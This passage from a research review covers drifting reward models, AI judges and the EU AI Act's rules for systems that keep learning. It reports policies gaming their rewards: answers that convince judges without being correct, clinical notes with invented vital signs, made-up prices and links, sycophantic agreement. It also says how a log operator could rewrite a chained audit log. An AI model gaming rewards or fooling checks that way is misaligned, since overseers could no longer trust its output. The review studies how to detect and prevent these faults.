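so a more confident mistake does more damage. This also explains why self-reward can work well at first. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, describes an experiment in which only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of rewards were. The wrong answers were so scattered that few of them matched the wrong majority. That protection disappears as the policy settles on one answer.

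Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems and corrupted the correct rewards in controlled ways to separate the causes of failure. More errors lowered the accuracy that training could reach, and enough of them made training collapse. For the same number of errors, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. In self-rewarding runs, errors accumulated and shifted toward rewarding wrong answers.

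Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect with an AI judge. A model with 4 billion parameters answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained to produce more answers it would accept. Zhou checked every answer against a hidden key, which served as an anchor set. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control run that rewarded matches with the key instead, the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

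Adding other AI judges helped little. Judges from three model families unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. Training against all three judges together did not solve the problem either. The policy had learned to make mistakes that look right to language models in general, so a judge from another company is not necessarily an independent check on correctness.

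Tan and colleagues nevertheless got good results from a group of models, beating the best self-rewarding alternative by 6.2% and coming within 3.6% of training with verified answers. This is probably because each of their models solved the problem itself, whereas Zhou's judges assessed an answer they were given. Zhou found the same effect with a single judge. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 72%.

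This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. The judge could do so here because Zhou had made the policy answer without showing its reasoning, which kept accuracy artificially low. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was only nine percentage points for a version of the policy that reasoned step by step and started at 84% accuracy. A question such as how to comfort a friend has no single answer for the judge to commit to and no answer key for calculating the gap.

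Biased preferences can grow in the same way as factual errors. Language models tend to favour their own writing, and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that self-rewarding training strengthens this tendency. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a grader may also become more lenient while the policy gets no better.

A small amount of outside information about which answers are correct can help a lot. *Checking the Checkers* reports that checking majority answers with formal proofs worked about as well as rewarding known correct answers, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 respectively. In another experiment, supplying correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Methods that stabilize training without any outside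 signal only delayed collapse.

### Updating the reward with outside judgments

One inexpensive option is to reuse existing human judgments. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the SAVE team, trained a reward model to write a critique of two answers before choosing one. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for bad reasons, and the team found flawed critiques behind 20–30% of correct choices. They therefore gave extra reward to critiques that made the same main points as a person's critique. Because people had written critiques for only part of the training data, the team trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict this extra reward for the rest.

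When the team trained MetaRM once and froze it, it became steadily less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed. Updating it at every training step kept it accurate. The human critiques came from an existing dataset, so each update compared new machine critiques with old human ones. This can correct for a changing model but not for a change in what people want. Overall, the extra reward raised average accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.)

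Ye and Benton instead collected new judgments during training from the stronger AI model that played the expert. The more successful of their two versions fine-tuned the reward model on these judgments at fixed intervals, while the other rewrote the reward model's instructions when the scores given by the expert fell.

The expert's written reasons were essential. When the reward model learned only from the numerical scores, each revision helped briefly, but within 200 steps the policy was exploiting the reward again. Detecting this early matters because Ye and Benton found the damage to a policy difficult to reverse. They also found that the expert's scores could fall while remaining positively correlated with the reward model's, so an audit that checked only for a positive correlation could miss the problem.

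This procedure would be expensive if human experts did the grading. For the story-writing model, the schedule that required the fewest grades used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps, and achieved about 80% of the possible improvement. At ten minutes a story, the first batch alone would take one person 500 hours.

### Which eight notes to label

When the labelling budget is small, the choice of which examples to label could matter a great deal. Ye and Benton found no benefit from choosing outputs on which the reward model was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert. However, they chose from about 100 outputs of the current policy, so no selection method could have picked out a fault too rare to appear among them.

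Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, deliberately looked for such faults. Their policy wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and an AI judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge gave credit for recording vital signs such as blood pressure, even if the policy had invented them. Only 1.6% of the original policy's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a random sample of eight notes has an 88% chance of including no such notes.

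The researchers' method, envelope sampling, finds these notes by letting a policy exploit the faulty judge:

1. Train a trial policy on the uncorrected judge's scores.
2. Draw notes from the trial policy, giving extra weight to those it rarely writes.
3. Have a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, score eight of them and flag invented findings.
4. Have another model rewrite the judge's rubric in light of those eight notes.
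5. Discard the trial policy and train the original one on the revised judge's scores.

The mathematical argument concerns regret, which here means how far the final policy falls short of one trained on the true reward. The researchers prove that

regret ≤ C × V / (2τ)

where τ is again the strength of the penalty for straying and V is the variance of the revised judge's remaining errors on the kind of outputs chosen for labelling. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often a trained policy might produce an output and how often the labelling sample would include it. If training could raise the share of notes with invented vital signs from 1.6% to 20%, then labelling the original policy's notes gives a C of at least 12. Envelope sampling chooses outputs so as to make C as small as possible across all rewards within a set distance of the judge's. The proof assumes that the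 true reward is within that distance, which developers usually can't verify.

After 128 training updates, the two ways of choosing notes had led to very different policies.

| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score from GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised using ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised using envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

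Both trained policies wrote more complete notes by the original judge's standard. Envelope sampling barely raised quality above the starting point, so its main benefit was preventing harm. The source of truth was also an AI model rather than a doctor, and may have missed errors a doctor would notice.

A test of sycophancy instead used trivia questions with known answers. An AI model answered after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement. The researchers calculated the trained model's answers from the formula in the first section rather than running the training. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before training and would have been wrong 37.7% of the time after training on the uncorrected judge. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, whereas using 256 envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%.

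In both tests, the judge was revised once, before the final training. Repeating the revision as the policy changes is left for later work.

### Repairing the reward of a purchasing assistant

G-CAST, the system that Yu and colleagues built for Alibaba's purchasing assistant, revises its reward repeatedly because the assistant keeps gaining tools. It treats the reward and the policy as a pair:

1. The current policy makes eight attempts at each of a sample of real requests, and the current reward scores them.
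2. A reliability check looks for signs that the scores are wrong. If it finds any, training stops and an audit collects the suspect attempts, along with reference judgments of them.
3. A proposed repair must identify the scoring error it is meant to correct.
4. Offline tests apply the repaired reward to the suspect attempts, to attempts known to be good, and to stored attempts that the old reward has already scored.
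5. A trial run trains a candidate policy on the repaired reward.
6. If the reward and the candidate pass a joint evaluation, G-CAST adopts both. Otherwise it keeps the previous pair.

The trial run can reveal new ways for a policy trained on the reward to exploit it, whereas the offline tests show only how the reward scores existing attempts.

An audit of high-scoring attempts showed why the average reward is a poor warning sign. In two groups of suspicious cases, 84% and 82% of the high scores were undeserved. In those attempts, the assistant had called a suitable search tool but then given prices, phone numbers or product links that were not in the results. Yu and colleagues added a penalty for details that appear in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. Software can check this without using another model as a judge.

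G-CAST gets its external ground truth from executable checks, reference answers verified by a teacher model, and audits. Human auditing now takes about 30 minutes a round instead of two person-days. The system has rejected two proposed rewards and three candidate policies.

Yu and colleagues also compared three ways of handling the reward after the assistant had to start using "skills", which are written procedures for particular tasks.

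| Measure | Fixed reward | One untested update | Repeated, tested updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average evaluation reward | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| Correct skill chosen | 68.7% | 69.6% | 86.7% |
| Score for following the skill's procedure | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.523 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that testing the updates explains the third version's advantage, but that version also received more updates, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The average also favours the third policy, because it is based on the final version of the reward, which that policy's training reward had been moving towards. The improvement in choosing the correct skill is better evidence because it depends less on how the parts of the reward are weighted.

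### Keeping the scorer frozen

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, let an AI assistant learn from its work but kept its scoring model frozen to prevent the reward from drifting. The assistant completed a long series of office or research tasks. It got feedback once on each task, then attempted that task seven more times in copies of the original workspace. The scoring model, a copy of the original model, turned the feedback into a rubric and scored the new attempts against it. The assistant trained on the differences between their scores.

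The scores were too high on average, but adding a constant to every score does not affect training. The researchers left the user's own score out of the comparison because an accurate score of 0.6 would look low next to inflated ones.

Learning this way raised the assistant's average score on unseen research tasks from 21.3 to 41.2, compared with 37.0 for training only on the attempts that received feedback. On unseen office tasks, the average score rose from 40.2 to 46.8, compared with 44.5 for training only on those attempts. The assistant still did better than the untrained model when 80% of the feedback was misleading, although that test ran for only 20 training steps.

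The study did not test an updated scorer, so it cannot show that freezing was the better choice. Other evidence is mixed. MetaRM lost accuracy when frozen. *Checking the Checkers* describes a scorer based on the model's own confidence. The policy exploited the frozen version after about 100 steps, while an updated version lasted the full 150 steps of the experiment. In longer runs elsewhere, that kind of reward collapsed anyway.

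Whether the scorer's parameters change may therefore matter less than whether it keeps receiving outside information. The frozen scorer received new feedback with every task, so its rubric changed even though its parameters did not. SAVE's parameters changed at every step, but it received no outside information. The frozen design lets an auditor check a disputed score later by rerunning the same scorer with the same rubric.

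### No long trial with real users

Most of these experiments were short, and AI models often took the place of people.

| Design | Outside truth during training | Extent of the test |
|---|---|---|
| SAVE | None | Two small policies, three training algorithms |
| Online MetaRM | Human critiques from an existing dataset | Reward models of 7 and 32 billion parameters |
| Online expert feedback | A stronger AI model | Two tasks, one or two runs per method |
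| Envelope sampling | A stronger AI model, or known answers | One revision, up to 128 training updates |
| G-CAST | Executable checks, reference answers and audits | Four periods of requests on one platform |
| Assistant with a frozen scorer | One simulated user's feedback per task | Series of 1,800 and 2,000 tasks |

An AI expert is a convenient substitute for a person, but it doesn't get tired, leave the company or come to trust the policy too much. Disagreement among human experts could also make a revised reward less stable than it was in these experiments. The simulated users were similarly limited because the assistant's tasks were written in advance, so a misleading report on one task could not change what the user asked for next.

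G-CAST is the only one of these designs in a live product, but Yu and colleagues evaluated the policy on 400 stored requests and did not report whether buyers found better suppliers or came to rely on wrong prices. The experiment therefore cannot reveal the kind of feedback contamination that threatens intensive care models.

These experiments also don't show what happens after dozens of separately approved revisions. A company that revised its reward model weekly would make 52 revisions a year, enough for bio-creep to cause a substantial decline. To detect such a decline, researchers would need to follow real users for months and keep a randomly chosen group on an unchanged version for comparison.

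## Two designs for recording changes to a learning system

Cursor has described two faults in Composer's reward, but not when it corrected them. Anyone reviewing such a change would want the developers' reasons for it and proof that they made it as described. Developers can give their reasons in a Reward Report, a document that explains what a deployed system optimizes for and why they revise it. To supply proof, a 2026 design for credit screening records every proposed change in a log that is hard to alter unnoticed.

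### What a Reward Report contains

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a six-section "living document" that developers revise for as long as a system is in use.

| Section | Main questions |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and since when has it used this reward? |
| Optimization intent | What is the system for, and which measures are in the reward? |
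| Institutional interface | Whom does it affect, and how can they contest its decisions? |
| Implementation | How did the developers build and weight the reward, and how often do they retrain? |
| Evaluation | How did they test the system, and how well do the tests predict its behaviour in use? |
| System maintenance | When will they revise the report, and what has changed so far? |

The second section separates performance metrics, which developers include in the reward or use to tune the system, from oversight metrics, which they only monitor. In Meta's hearts experiment, the predicted number of hearts was a performance metric. The share of answers that said goodbye would have been a good oversight metric.

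System maintenance has three parts. The reporting cadence is how often the developers will revisit the report and why they chose that interval. Update triggers are events that force an earlier revision, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a demand from a group that can call for an audit. The changelog gives the date and reason for each change, with reference to earlier reports. Developers should also record what they expect a planned change to do, so that others can later check the prediction.

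Gilbert and colleagues want this section to establish who is accountable for the system, its management and the periodic reports. Their blank template has fields for which organization owns the system and who completed the report, but none for who approves a change. A developer could therefore fill in every field and still leave the same gap in responsibility that researchers found in hospitals.

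### An assumption recorded and later revised

One of the paper's examples is a hypothetical traffic controller at a freeway exit in California. It advises self-driving cars on speed and lane, so that they smooth out stop-and-go waves in the traffic around them. Its reward is

25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × (total shortfall in following gaps)

where v is the speed of traffic in metres per second, 25 is the desired speed, and a controlled car has a shortfall if it follows less than one second behind the vehicle in front. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two controlled cars follow at half a second, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 19.9.

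| Version | Date | Changelog entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | October 2020 | Developers have tested the controller only in simulation |
| 0.2 | January 2021 | The controller goes live, and state and city officials agree to meet every six weeks |
| 0.3 | February 2021 | Developers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres |
| 0.4 | April 2021 | Officials report that the controller "throttles" diesel vehicles, and begin to measure diesel traffic |
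| 0.5 | May 2021 | Diesel traffic at the exit has fallen significantly, but officials change nothing |
| 0.6 | June 2021 | Residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets, and officials set up a taskforce |

The developers had assumed that 500 metres of road was enough to reproduce real traffic. Version 0.3 revised this assumption because the live controller earned less reward than the simulation had predicted. The report also records that the developers considered whether the simulated drivers behaved unrealistically, but rejected this explanation because traffic engineers had compared those drivers with data from 2019 and found them representative. If the shortfall returned, a new engineer would know what had already been ruled out and on what evidence.

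The format did less well with the diesel problem. In June, officials used the changelog to trace the residents' complaints to the throttling they had recorded ten weeks earlier, but recording it had not prevented the harm. The report listed a significant shift in an oversight metric as a possible trigger for a review, and left officials to decide what was significant. In May they noted a "significant decline" and carried on. The measures in the reward were still within their desired limits in June, so they gave no warning.

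Changelogs kept by hand can also be wrong or incomplete. This one dates the discovery of the throttling to version 0.4, while another section of the same report dates it to 0.3. A second example covers MovieLens, a real film recommender, which began to reward popularity in version 4.0. It now ranks films by 0.9 × predicted rating + 0.1 × recent popularity, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A film with values of 0.90 and 0.20 used to rank above one with 0.85 and 0.90, but now ranks below it, with a score of 0.83 against 0.855. The report's metrics section explains this change, but the changelog entry for version 4.0 omits it.

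### What this adds to a model card

A model card describes one model at one time. A company could publish a new card for every version, but Gilbert and colleagues argue that the series would still omit why the developers chose a particular learning algorithm, what they expected from it, and what evidence would change their minds.

Model cards also suit single models better than systems with many parts. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) gives the example of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in 2022. Several of its classifiers depend on one another and on user feedback, so a separate card for each would not explain why the whole chatbot failed. OpenAI's April 2025 update had a similar problem, because each change had looked beneficial on its own.

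Gilbert and colleagues drafted a Reward Report for BlenderBot 3 with help from Meta's team. Filling in the template revealed that Meta had not made public how often it would retrain the chatbot, and that its team had not specified what would trigger a revision of the report. Meta had not updated the chatbot by January 2023, so this example did not test the changelog.

Mehta and colleagues, who include the lead author of the original proposal, criticize Reward Reports for not tracking performance on key metrics over time. They suggest scoring user feedback against standard measures and using the results in regular revisions. They also cite environmental impact statements, which US agencies have had to write since the 1970s, as a warning. These statements often became justifications for a project instead of a way to hold anyone accountable for its effects.

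No organization appears to have adopted Reward Reports for a system it runs. The project's website links to a template and a guide for contributors but names no company or agency that uses the format. An earlier white paper from the same group, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), expressed the hope that the reports would become part of certification and that regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission would use them. Mozilla's *Auditing AI* (2023) lists Reward Reports among eight projects that would each receive up to $50,000 in funding. Companies may be reluctant to adopt the format partly because a frank report would disclose a system's reward and its known faults.

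### A credit system that can change only its text

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) starts from the needs of a bank supervisor, who has to review specific changes. The "harness" is the text and code around a language model. In this design, the model's weights stay fixed, and software may edit only the instructions, the logic for calling tools, and the choice of procedures from a library.

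The design was tested in a simulation of credit screening. The system flags a case if an owner with a stake of at least 25% has a "hit", such as an official designation or bad press. Then the rule changes. In one version of the test, the system must multiply stakes along the chain of ownership, so someone who owns 40% of a company that owns half the borrower now has a stake of 20%. The old instructions flag too many cases, and the software searches for an edit that fixes this.

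Every proposed edit must pass a gate, which tests it on past cases. The first condition is a significant reduction in the kind of error that prompted the edit:

(b − c)/n − 1.96 × standard error > 0

Here b is the number of cases in which the edit removes that error, c is the number in which it introduces the error, and n is the number in which the error could occur. The second condition is that the edit gets wrong at most 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right.

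One proposed edit told the system to ignore official designations. Among 4,561 cases, it removed 287 false alarms and introduced 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points that easily met the first condition. But the gate rejected the edit because it also turned 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) into errors, as the system would now clear designated owners it should flag.

Akhtyamov compared the gate with a simpler check that accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in the latest 500 cases.

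| Result over 90 runs | With the gate | With the simpler check |
|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Edits accepted | 144 | 550 |
| Accepted edits that increased errors on held-out cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of flags missed | 0 | 49 |

The simpler check failed because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones. They saw the false alarms but not most of the wrongly cleared cases, so an edit that stopped the system from flagging looked like an improvement.

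The gate needs labels that follow the new rule. When it used labels from the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the correct repair 470 times. Someone therefore has to write the new rule in a form that software can use to relabel the stored cases automatically. An outdated anchor set could likewise block a reward model that had correctly learned what users now want.

The fixed limit of 0.5% was sometimes too strict. In the hardest setting, random errors pushed the correct repair over the limit, and the system recovered in only five of ten runs. With a limit of 1%, it recovered in all ten and still accepted no harmful edits.

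These results show that the gate can choose well from a list of edits, but not that a language model would propose good ones. The simulation used a random search instead of a language model, and the search picked from a fixed set of edits that included the right answer. Akhtyamov also concedes that zero harmful edits is a weak result, because the held-out cases came from the same stream as the gate's own test cases.

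### What a chained log can prove

Each version of the harness has a digest, a short code computed from its full text that changes if even one character changes. For each proposed edit, the gate logs the digests of the versions before and after the edit, along with its decision, before anything is released. The log includes rejected edits, so an auditor can count the attempts that came before a success.

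The records form a chain. Software adds the previous record's digest to each new record before computing the new record's own digest, as *enclawed* (2026) describes for a similar log. If someone alters record 5, its digest no longer matches the one stored in record 6. Removing or reordering records also causes a mismatch. All 540 logs from the credit simulation, with 43,814 records in total, passed a check for such mismatches. Nobody had tried to tamper with the logs, so this result confirms that the software works but does not test it against an attacker.

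A company that controls both the log and the checking software can alter the log without detection. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for screening genetic designs, explains that such an operator could rewrite the log from any point and recompute every later digest. Deleting the newest records is even easier, because the shortened chain remains valid. An outside party can detect both kinds of tampering if it holds the latest digest and the number of records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the integrity check for Amazon's cloud logs relies on trusting Amazon, which makes it of little use in a dispute with the company.

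Even an intact log may be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the constructed example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of any approval. The firm's claim is false, and the agent's log alone could not have shown this. For a reward model, an auditor could compare the change log with a separate record of which versions scored answers, and look for versions missing from the change log.

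The log also does not ensure that a version will behave as it did before. If the lender rents its language model from a supplier and the supplier changes the model, the same instructions may produce different decisions.

### Whether anyone can review a weight update

Akhtyamov keeps the weights fixed because supervisors expect every change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to reverse it. An edit to a named instruction can easily have all four. Retraining slightly shifts a huge number of parameters, and the result "cannot be diffed into named changes", so a reviewer cannot tell from the parameters what the system will do differently.

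But a weight update can also have all four. The event that triggered retraining is its cause, held-out cases can test it, a named person can approve it, and restoring an earlier checkpoint can undo it. The FDA authorizes plans for retraining medical devices on much the same basis. Developers can also put the weights themselves in a chain. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) describes a test with ten successive versions of a classifier, in which a tiny change to the third altered its digest and those of all seven later versions.

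A readable change can still be unsafe. The lung transplant model had only 15 parameters, and anyone could have listed how each refit changed them, but only new patients' outcomes showed that the predictions had become almost meaningless. With a real language model, a new sentence in the instructions may also affect cases it doesn't mention.

The argument for named changes is stronger when something goes wrong. If one of five text edits does harm, staff can often remove it and keep the other four. With retrained weights, they usually have to restore a whole earlier version. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it settled for a version of GPT-4o that was still too sycophantic because it did not want to lose other improvements.

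If the weights are fixed, the system can learn only what its instructions and procedures can express. Ye and Benton's experiments suggest that this can be a large limitation for reward models, since rewriting the instructions achieved much less than fine-tuning did.

Developers can still name the parts of a reward that people can read. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues count rubrics, prompts, thresholds and the rules for combining scores as parts of the reward, and recommend versioning them with the model. The user ratings that OpenAI added would have appeared in such a record as a named change, regardless of how the weights changed.

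### Linking the reasons to the log

In a Reward Report for that update, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was adding the ratings, what it expected to happen, and which oversight metrics might reveal a problem. A chained log could have established which version was in use on a given day and which tests it had passed. Neither would have shown that the new answers were worse, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

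The two designs would work well together. If each log record included the digest of the matching changelog entry, and an outside party held the latest digest, developers could not quietly rewrite their reasons or predictions afterwards. This arrangement would also have settled when the traffic officials first recorded the diesel problem. It would not improve the reasons themselves. The 540 logs that passed the check came from 90 runs of each of six versions of the credit system, including the version that accepted 309 harmful edits.

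## What AI laws require when a deployed system keeps learning

Few developers will publish a frank account of their reward, or keep a log that outsiders can check, unless a law requires it. The European Union's AI Act is the most relevant law because it has rules written for systems that keep learning after release. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws about the most powerful models. None of the four laws regulates reward models by name, so they can apply to reward models only through the products those models help to train.

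A hypothetical company can show how far the duties reach. It built its own large language model and offers it as a chatbot in Europe and the United States. Every Monday it retrains its reward model on the past week's user feedback. It then trains the served model, the one users talk to, on the new scores and releases it on Thursday, for a total of 52 versions a year. The company also sells employers a recruiting tool that ranks job applicants. The tool runs on the same model, and the company updates it the same way.

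### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act's rules on systems that keep learning apply only to those it classes as high-risk. These include products and safety components that already need a third-party safety assessment, and systems for listed purposes in eight areas, such as education, law enforcement and employment. The recruiting tool is high-risk. A general chatbot normally isn't, but the way it is marketed can make it so. The European Commission released draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on May 19, 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Under the draft, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable must consistently exclude high-risk uses, and a line in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote such uses (summarized by datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification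 of High-Risk AI Systems*).

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and to August 2, 2028 for products and their safety components. It also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising most systems whose provider built the underlying model, which would include both of the company's products. The AI Office can order a company to explain its systems, give access to them and keep any documents the Office considers necessary, and its investigators could use these powers to ask about a reward model.

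### When an update needs a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The text published by the Council of the European Union in 2024 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

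*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, makes an explicit exception for systems that keep learning. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". It is unclear whether that covers a weekly update that an employee has to approve. This may not matter much, because the general definition of a substantial modification already excludes any change that the provider foresaw.

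The exception resembles the US system for approving changes to a medical device in advance, but nobody outside the company has to approve the plan for the recruiting tool. For every listed purpose except biometrics, such as face recognition, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The company would therefore write the plan, assess it, and later decide whether an update falls within it. A regulator could disagree with that decision, but only after finding out about the update.

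How much a company can change its system without a new assessment depends on how broadly it wrote the first one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls that breadth a strategic choice. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the series support or input, though the paper states that its views are the author's own.) The paper gives the example of a retailer that retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are the same kind as before, but the tool's accuracy for different demographic groups may change. The paper also lists training on new human feedback as a change that may alter a system's risks, and argues that even planned learning must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

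Suppose the company's plan covers weekly retraining on recruiters' corrections, and one week an engineer adds recruiters' thumbs-up ratings to the reward. The exception no longer covers the update, because the new signal wasn't in the plan. But the change is substantial only if it affects compliance, and the company would judge that with its own tests. Those tests could miss a problem, as OpenAI's tests of its April 2025 update did.

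### Duties that reach the reward model

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the reward model directly. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must appropriately mitigate any such feedback loops.

The recruiting tool has a feedback loop. If it ranks 100 applicants and the employer interviews the top 20, the company gets feedback only on those 20. A reward model that wrongly marks down people with career breaks will therefore rarely receive data that could correct the mistake. The employer could also interview a few applicants chosen at random from the other 80, which would serve the same purpose as withholding predictions from some patients in intensive care. The Act doesn't specify which measures are appropriate.

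The word "biased" may also limit the duty. It plainly covers discrimination between groups of applicants, but less clearly covers a reward model that has come to favour confident or flattering answers from everyone, although that is also a feedback loop.

Providers must also document their systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what they must record, including "what the system is designed to optimise for", the reasons for key design choices, and relevant changes over the system's life. For a system trained with a reward model, an honest answer to the first item would have to describe the reward. The annex does not explicitly require the weight of each signal or the reward model version used for each release, so a company might write only "helpful and accurate rankings".

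| Duty for the recruiting tool | Does it reach the reward model? |
|---|---|
| Limit biased feedback loops (Article 15) | Yes, if the loop passes through it |
| Examine training data for bias (Article 10) | Probably, if preference data count as the tool's training data |
| Record what the system optimises for (Annex IV) | Yes, but in unspecified detail |
| Describe planned changes and keep signed test reports (Annex IV) | Only if the plan includes changes to the reward |
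| Tell customers about planned changes (Article 13) | Only if the plan includes changes to the reward |
| Monitor the tool in use (Article 72) | Indirectly, when an investigation traces a fault back to it |

The entry on Article 10 is uncertain because the Act defines training data as data used to fit an AI system's learnable parameters. Recruiters' feedback trains the reward model, whose scores then train the tool. A company could therefore argue that the feedback isn't the tool's training data. This argument seems weak because the feedback determines what the tool learns, but no guidance settles the question.

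The reward model is unlikely to be a high-risk system in its own right. It may well meet the Act's broad definition of an AI system, but its purpose, scoring a model's outputs during training, is not one the Act lists as high-risk.

Authorities can ask to see the technical documentation for ten years after the system's release, but in many cases providers must keep automatic logs for only six months. After a year of weekly updates, the logs from the first 26 versions could be gone, leaving only what the provider chose to record as a relevant change.

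### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires providers to collect and review experience from the system's use so they can tell when it needs correcting. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu calls this monitoring key to addressing risks from systems that keep learning. Providers must base the monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Omnibus dropped an earlier idea of a binding template, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties begin.

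A provider that has reason to think its system no longer meets the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them, according to CMS, a law firm. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the recruiting tool could qualify, but a gradual decline in the quality of its rankings would not, even if thousands of applicants lost interviews because of it.

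### How a series of small changes could escape review

Suppose the tool originally shortlists 20% of women and 20% of men, and each weekly update lowers the figure for women by 0.1 percentage points. No single update looks important, but after a year of this bio-creep the tool shortlists only 14.8% of women.

The Act provides some protection against this. Its requirements apply throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare accuracy levels that customers can hold it to. If the company's plan sets a fixed limit on the gap between men and women, the updates will eventually exceed it. But the definition of a substantial modification refers to "a change" and does not require providers to add changes together. A plan that compared each version only with the one before would never flag the accumulated change.

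As a remedy, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. It presents this as an option for the AI Office and warns that the burden on companies would have to be weighed against the benefit. The burden need not be large, because a company could rerun the tests from its first assessment every few months and compare the new results with the original ones.

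Older systems could escape the high-risk rules more completely. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The original Act treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification. If the company releases its recruiting tool in November 2027 and nobody regards weekly retraining as a significant change, the tool could keep learning for years outside the rules. The company's defence would be that no update had changed the design. It could not rely on a list of planned changes, because it would never have carried out the first assessment.

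Changing one system can also harm another that nobody has modified. CERRE describes a hospital where one vendor's model estimates the risk of surgery, and two other systems use the estimate to advise on anaesthetics and set alarm thresholds. The vendor recalibrates its model under a plan agreed in advance, and its accuracy improves. But the other two systems may get worse, because the new scores differ from those their makers used to validate them. Similarly, if several products share a reward model, a revision that improves a chatbot could harm a recruiting tool.

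The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE finds it unclear whether an A/B test of a new version inside an existing product counts as research or as deployment. A company that tests new versions on some of its users every week may therefore not know whether the rules apply to those tests.

### General-purpose models

Most of these rules don't apply to the chatbot if it isn't high-risk, but separate duties apply to the language model behind it. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and adds stricter duties for those powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". These duties have applied since August 2025.

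The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run starts as part of that model's lifecycle. The company's 52 weekly versions therefore legally count as one model. The company must still keep the model's documentation up to date. Like the documentation for high-risk systems, it covers what the model is designed to optimise for.

CERRE notes that a different company can become the model's provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. This is a poor measure of a change in reward, because a new reward signal can change a chatbot's manner within days. If each weekly update used 0.1% of the original computing power, the updates would take more than six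 years to reach a third, even if regulators added them together.

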